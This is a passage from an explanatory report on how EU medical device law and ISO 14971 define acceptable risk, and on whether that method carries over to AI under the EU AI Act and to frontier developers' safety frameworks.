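Regulation (EU) 2017/745 replaced the directive and took effect in May 2021. Under Section 2 of its Annex I, reducing risks as far as possible means reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer therefore does not have to, for example, lower the power of an electrosurgical unit until it no longer cuts.

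Other sections of the new Annex I settle several of the older disputes:

- *Small risks*: manufacturers must minimise "all known and foreseeable risks", as the Commission had argued.
- *Acceptability criteria*: each residual risk and the overall residual risk must be "judged acceptable", so manufacturers can use criteria.
- *Benefits*: all risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The wording still does not make clear whether this requires a separate analysis for each one.
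- *Warnings*: information for safety is the third kind of risk control, and informing users of residual risks is a separate duty. This is the distinction the notified bodies drew in 2014.

The definition does not mention cost. It lets a manufacturer stop reducing risk only when going further would worsen the balance of benefit and risk, and a control's expense alone does not worsen that balance. Section 8 refers to benefits from the device's performance in normal use, which a higher price does not change. This weakens any argument that a high price reduces the device's benefit by keeping it from patients who need it. The wording therefore makes it hard to reject a useful control on cost alone.

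Cost can still matter indirectly, because manufacturers must take account of the state of the art, and a control that is too expensive for anyone to adopt is unlikely to become accepted good practice. The EU has not dropped ALARP entirely. The sister regulation on laboratory tests, (EU) 2017/746, uses the phrase "reduced to a level as low as reasonably practicable" in at least one requirement.

### One more sensor

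The infusion pump from the previous section shows why these differences matter. With its valve, the pump's overdose risk is 1 in 2 million infusions, half the manufacturer's limit. Suppose an engineer proposes an expensive flow sensor that would prevent four out of five of the remaining overdoses. Over 10 million infusions, overdoses would seriously harm one patient instead of five. The sensor would also sometimes stop the pump by mistake, and the interrupted treatment would seriously harm one other patient, so on balance the sensor would spare three people.

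| Rules | Must the manufacturer add the sensor? | Can cost decide the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 standard | No, because the risk already meets the limit | Yes |
| 2012 annexes | Yes, because it improves safety | No |
| 2017 Regulation | Probably, because it reduces the risk and improves the benefit-risk ratio | Not directly |

Under the consensus paper, the manufacturer could have left the sensor out if the pump already had the controls in a harmonised standard for infusion pumps. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer could argue that protective measures are required only "where appropriate" and that the state of the art does not include such a sensor. That argument would be reasonable if no comparable pump had one, but poor if most did.

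If mistaken stops instead harmed 20 patients in 10 million infusions, the manufacturer could leave the sensor out under all three sets of rules. The new risk would be twice its own limit, the sensor would not improve safety, and the benefit-risk ratio would get worse.

### The gap after 2019

The 2019 edition first appeared in Europe without any Annexes Z. The final draft had five, three for the old directives and two for the new regulations, according to BSI's *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements*. The standards bodies left them out because comments from an independent review of the annexes were taking a long time to resolve, and they did not want to delay the rest of the text.

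The European Commission and the standards bodies also had to agree on a formal request before any standard could be harmonised under the new regulations. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, Cenelec, did not accept the first request, issued in May 2020. The Commission repealed it and issued a new one, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 14.4.2021 on a standardisation request* (2021).

Manufacturers had to combine two editions. One manufacturer told Johner Institut that it had moved to the 2019 edition to reflect the state of the art, but its notified body also demanded compliance with Annex ZA of the 2012 edition. The institute advised it to follow both.

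CEN published the missing annexes in December 2021 as amendment A11. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, the standard matches the law more closely than it did in 2012, partly because the regulations set out the risk management process in more detail. In place of a list of content deviations, the amendment requires the manufacturer to ensure that its acceptability policy leads to criteria that comply with the Regulation. The technical content of the standard did not change.

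In May 2022 the Commission cited the amended standard under both regulations (BSI, *Further amendment to lists of harmonised standards*). By then the Regulation on medical devices had applied for almost a year without a harmonised version of ISO 14971. The standard is entry 16 in the April 2025 version of the list in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021).

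The presumption of conformity from this citation is limited. For most of the requirements listed in the table in amendment A11 to EN ISO 14971:2019, the standard covers the process but not how a manufacturer carries it out for a particular device. The table omits Sections 1 and 2 of the Regulation's Annex I, which contain the general test of acceptable risk and the definition of "as far as possible", so the standard does not address them. The pump's manufacturer can therefore rely on the standard to show that it has a suitable process, but not to show that it was right to leave out the sensor.

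In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025), after an evaluation found that compliance costs were high and often disproportionate. These are mainly the costs of certification, clinical evidence and paperwork, rather than the cost of making a device safer.

Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the simplification in December. The Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The Commission expects final adoption in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, the 2017 definition of "as far as possible" remains in force.

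## Why do writers on AI risk cite ISO 14971, and does its method carry over?

Writers on AI risk cite ISO 14971 in three contexts. Manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI already use the standard. The EU's 2024 AI Act has a test of acceptable risk that closely resembles the one for medical devices. Researchers also compare the standard with the safety policies of companies that build the most capable AI models. The standard's method carries over almost unchanged to AI in medical devices, but much less easily to general-purpose models.

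### AI inside medical devices

Software that looks for tumours in X-ray images is a medical device, so ISO 14971 applies to it. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on devices whose software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The guidance follows ISO 14971 clause by clause and, as ISO (2026) stated in the final draft, does not change its requirements.

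Most of the additions concern hazards that older guidance hardly covered. According to NSF, the most useful part is a 15-row table of hazards, harms and possible controls. It includes overtrust in the device and overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it performs badly on new patients. There is also a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to a fully autonomous device that keeps learning. If a device's safety depends on monitoring its performance after sale, the manufacturer should state in the risk management plan when it will retrain the model and when it will return to an earlier version.

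ISO also distinguishes a model's acceptance criteria, which set how well it must perform in tests, from the risk acceptability criteria. Suppose a manufacturer requires its model to find 95% of tumours. A model that finds 96% passes, but this does not show whether missing the other 4% is an acceptable risk. That depends on how much harm a missed tumour causes and whether a radiologist also checks the image. Manufacturers should set both sets of criteria before they have any results.

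The final draft has no advice specific to machine learning on the policy for setting risk acceptability criteria, and refers manufacturers to the 2020 guidance. It also gives few numbers. NSF notes that the draft mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance but doesn't explain how to work them out.

The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, although ISO 14971 still applies to them. NSF finds the boundary hard to draw because these models fit ISO's definition of machine learning. A manufacturer might, for example, use a language model only to sort cases into fixed categories. Still, the exclusion is consistent with the guidance's assumption that a model has a limited range of outputs and known correct answers to test against.

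### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, and to most medical devices that contain AI. Article 9 requires a risk management system. Under paragraph 5, the relevant residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement, but in practice it will usually be the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its name.

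The legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino showed in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) that the European Commission's 2021 draft of this provision closely followed the device rules. The draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but left out the Medical Device Regulation's definition of that phrase, which lets a manufacturer stop reducing risk when further reduction would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. They expected the omission to revive the problems of the 2012 dispute.

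They argued that a provider can always add one more safeguard, so an unqualified duty to reduce risk has no stopping point. Companies are also unlikely to ignore cost, and may hide that they have considered it. After the Commission's intervention on devices, one consultancy advised clients who wanted to consider the economic impact of risks to "create a separate document for that purpose". Companies would then justify stopping by pointing to the state of the art, which may mean little more than what the leading firms do. Google, for example, announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

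The notified bodies' complaints in 2014 support the point about stopping. The evidence of hidden cost judgements is weaker because it comes from a consultancy's advice, which does not show how many manufacturers followed it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a reasonableness test based on negligence law. The test depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. They also suggested ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Under ALARP, as they describe it, a company may leave out a safety measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

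They acknowledged a strong objection: commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs. Engineers would also have to weigh other people's rights before anyone had used the system. "As far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not tolerate companies putting savings first. Their answer was to resolve doubts in favour of caution, have regulators issue guidance, and give affected people a say. The final Act adopted only some of the wording they supported:

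| | Medical Device Regulation (2017) | Commission's draft AI Act (2021) | Parliament's version (2023) | AI Act as adopted (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each residual risk and the total | Judged acceptable | Judged acceptable | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Judged acceptable, for "relevant" residual risks and the total |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
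| Benefits | Weigh all risks against them | Not mentioned in the article | Weigh control measures against them | Not mentioned in the article |

The European Parliament also wanted providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, but the final Article 9 doesn't include this. The article therefore lacks one of the main safeguards against providers giving too much weight to their own costs.

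The phrase "technically feasible" also doesn't settle whether a provider may take cost into account. A company that sells software for screening job applications might be able to make it fairer to a small minority by collecting ten times as much data, at a cost greater than its expected revenue. This is technically feasible, so paragraph 5 seems to require it. But paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and the company could argue that the risk of unfairness to this minority falls outside that limit.

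Paragraph 3 also differs from ISO 14971. Read literally, it excludes from Article 9 any risk that the provider cannot reasonably reduce. Under ISO 14971, a medical device needs a benefit-risk analysis when a risk fails the criteria and cannot practicably be reduced.

Article 9 covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which makes acceptable risk harder to define. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) report that standard setters at CEN and Cenelec were reluctant to set thresholds for these risks because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups also wanted these decisions to stay within the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set thresholds with civil society. For instance, a consistent 20% gap between protected groups in job evaluation scores could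 require investigation, with a much lower threshold for access to medical care.

The European standard on AI risk management, EN 18228, is meant to help companies meet Article 9 of the AI Act. The AI Act standards were still to come in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Once the Official Journal lists them, providers that follow them will have a presumption of conformity.

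The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The device industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) acknowledged that it did not get this. Many manufacturers will therefore have to satisfy both sets of rules, though Article 9 of the AI Act lets them combine the two risk management processes. The Commission can also limit the AI Act where product law already has similar requirements, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

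### What frontier developers leave out

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish frontier safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), an Oxford-led paper, compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with several risk management standards, including ISO 14971.

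Writers on AI risk turned to standards like ISO 14971 because older safety-critical industries have tested them over decades. ISO 14971's definition of risk, which is based on harm, also suits the subject better than the one in ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which would include a lost contract.

The frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds: when a model can do something dangerous, the company must apply certain safeguards. The comparison found gaps in three areas:

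- *Justified criteria*: the companies seldom explained why they had chosen a particular threshold. Anthropic was among the most explicit, having loosely modelled its levels on US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.
- *Likelihood and severity*: the frameworks rarely linked a capability to how likely harm was or how serious it would be. It was unclear whether the same tier meant the same level of risk for biological weapons as for AI that automates AI research.
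- *Residual risk*: only some frameworks mentioned the risk left after safeguards. Meta assessed it to inform decisions about release. Microsoft compared risk before and after safeguards, and one of its criteria for deployment was that a model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk.

Microsoft's criterion comes closest to the overall evaluation in ISO 14971. Ziosi and colleagues recommended that developers explain whether and how they weigh residual risk against benefits. Their findings come from published documents, and the companies may do more internally. The frameworks were also ahead of general standards in some ways, such as using early signs of a dangerous capability to trigger deeper tests.

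AI developers could easily borrow another rule from ISO 14971. A manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically examine how the differences between the devices could affect hazardous situations. Meta and Anthropic also compare a new model with other models to decide how much testing it needs, but it was unclear whether they examined the differences in this way.

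### Models without a defined use

A device manufacturer starts from a specific intended use. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that a general-purpose model has a very broad purpose or none, and that it needs different safeguards for giving medical advice than for running a job interview. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based devices received the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU law, even though no standards covered AI in devices. Regulators could judge these devices because most had narrow uses and learned from well-defined data.

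Misuse is even harder to list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically set out how people might misuse their systems. A model's capabilities also depend on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

Supporters of borrowing from standards have a partial answer. Ziosi and colleagues noted in a 2025 comparison that a developer knows the context when it uses a model internally, and can learn about outside uses through contracts and monitoring. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also define the product's intended use. Device makers already face a similar problem with software they buy from suppliers, which they must assess and control when the supplier provides too little documentation. The method therefore works better for a particular product than for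 the underlying model, whose developer must consider uses that nobody has thought of yet.

### Probabilities without a track record

Some industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and there is no historical data on some of the risks they face, such as losing control of an AI system.

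Device manufacturers also face risks whose probability they cannot estimate, but their solutions transfer poorly to AI. One is to assume that the harm will occur, but almost no capable model would pass if its developer assumed that a catastrophe was certain. Another is to judge risks by severity alone, which would often give the same result with or without safeguards, since many safeguards only make harm less likely. For software, device makers rely on careful development, and engineers can check ordinary code piece by piece. Pouget and Zuhdi note that engineers cannot check most machine learning systems this way, and that an international standard for safety-related software recommends against AI in safety-critical systems for this reason.

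Researchers are adapting methods from nuclear power and other industries to fill this gap. One approach, described by Ziosi and colleagues in 2026, divides a scenario into steps and estimates the chance of each step without AI. It then uses test results and other evidence to estimate how much AI changes that chance. Researchers have applied this approach to nine cybersecurity risks.

An invented example shows how this could make residual risk explicit. To extort money from a company, an attacker must write a convincing email, break into the network and get the victim to pay:

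| | Email works | Break-in works | Victim pays | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2% |
| With a model | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 6% |
| With a model and safeguards | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 4.5% |

The model triples the attacker's chance of success, and the safeguards remove part of that increase. The calculation has the same form as P1 × P2 for a pump, and the developer could compare the final 4.5% with a limit set in advance. The developer would also need to estimate how many people will attempt the attack. The result is only as reliable as these inputs, which may have to come from expert judgement where data are scarce.

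Many developers instead consider *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If a developer allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases in a row can pass while the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). Ziosi and colleagues warn that this could hide a rise in risk across the industry. A fixed limit, like the one in a device's risk management plan, would reveal it.

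### Adding up unlike risks

Combining the risks of a medical device is difficult, even though most of them concern people's health. A frontier model can contribute to harms as different as financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from a biological weapon, discrimination and a general loss of trust. One technique weights each risk and adds them up. Another allows one risk to increase if another falls by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods suit frontier AI, and developers' frameworks often give no criteria for judging the total risk.

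Writers on AI risk also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under ISO 14971 it would, because a manufacturer must accept each risk separately before judging the total, so low risks elsewhere cannot make up for an unacceptable one. An AI developer could adopt this rule without measuring deaths and discrimination on a common scale, but it would still need a separate limit for each.

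### Who benefits, and who decides

A patient on an infusion pump usually receives the benefit as well as the risk, but frontier AI can benefit some people while putting others at risk. A small business that loses money to an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. A test like Microsoft's could weigh large benefits to customers against harm to people who receive none of them.

The difference is one of degree, since X-ray equipment can also expose hospital staff, and ISO counts benefits to public health. But a patient can often hear about the residual risks and refuse treatment, while the attacked business has no such choice. Disclosing a model's residual risks to its users therefore does little to protect others.

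This makes the question of who sets the criteria more important. Regulations and product standards limit a device manufacturer's choice of criteria, and notified bodies check many devices. Frontier developers have chosen different thresholds for similar risks, and they often select and pay their outside assessors. Some developers can also prevent publication of negative results. Ziosi and colleagues list possible remedies, including pooled funding, regulators assigning auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

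In 2025, Ziosi and colleagues asked developers to justify their criteria, reevaluate risks after applying safeguards, and record the reasons for their decisions. Developers can do this even when they cannot calculate a precise probability. Outsiders could then challenge a threshold or a decision to release a model, if the company published enough of its reasoning. Supporters of borrowing from standards do not claim that the standards can supply the missing limits.
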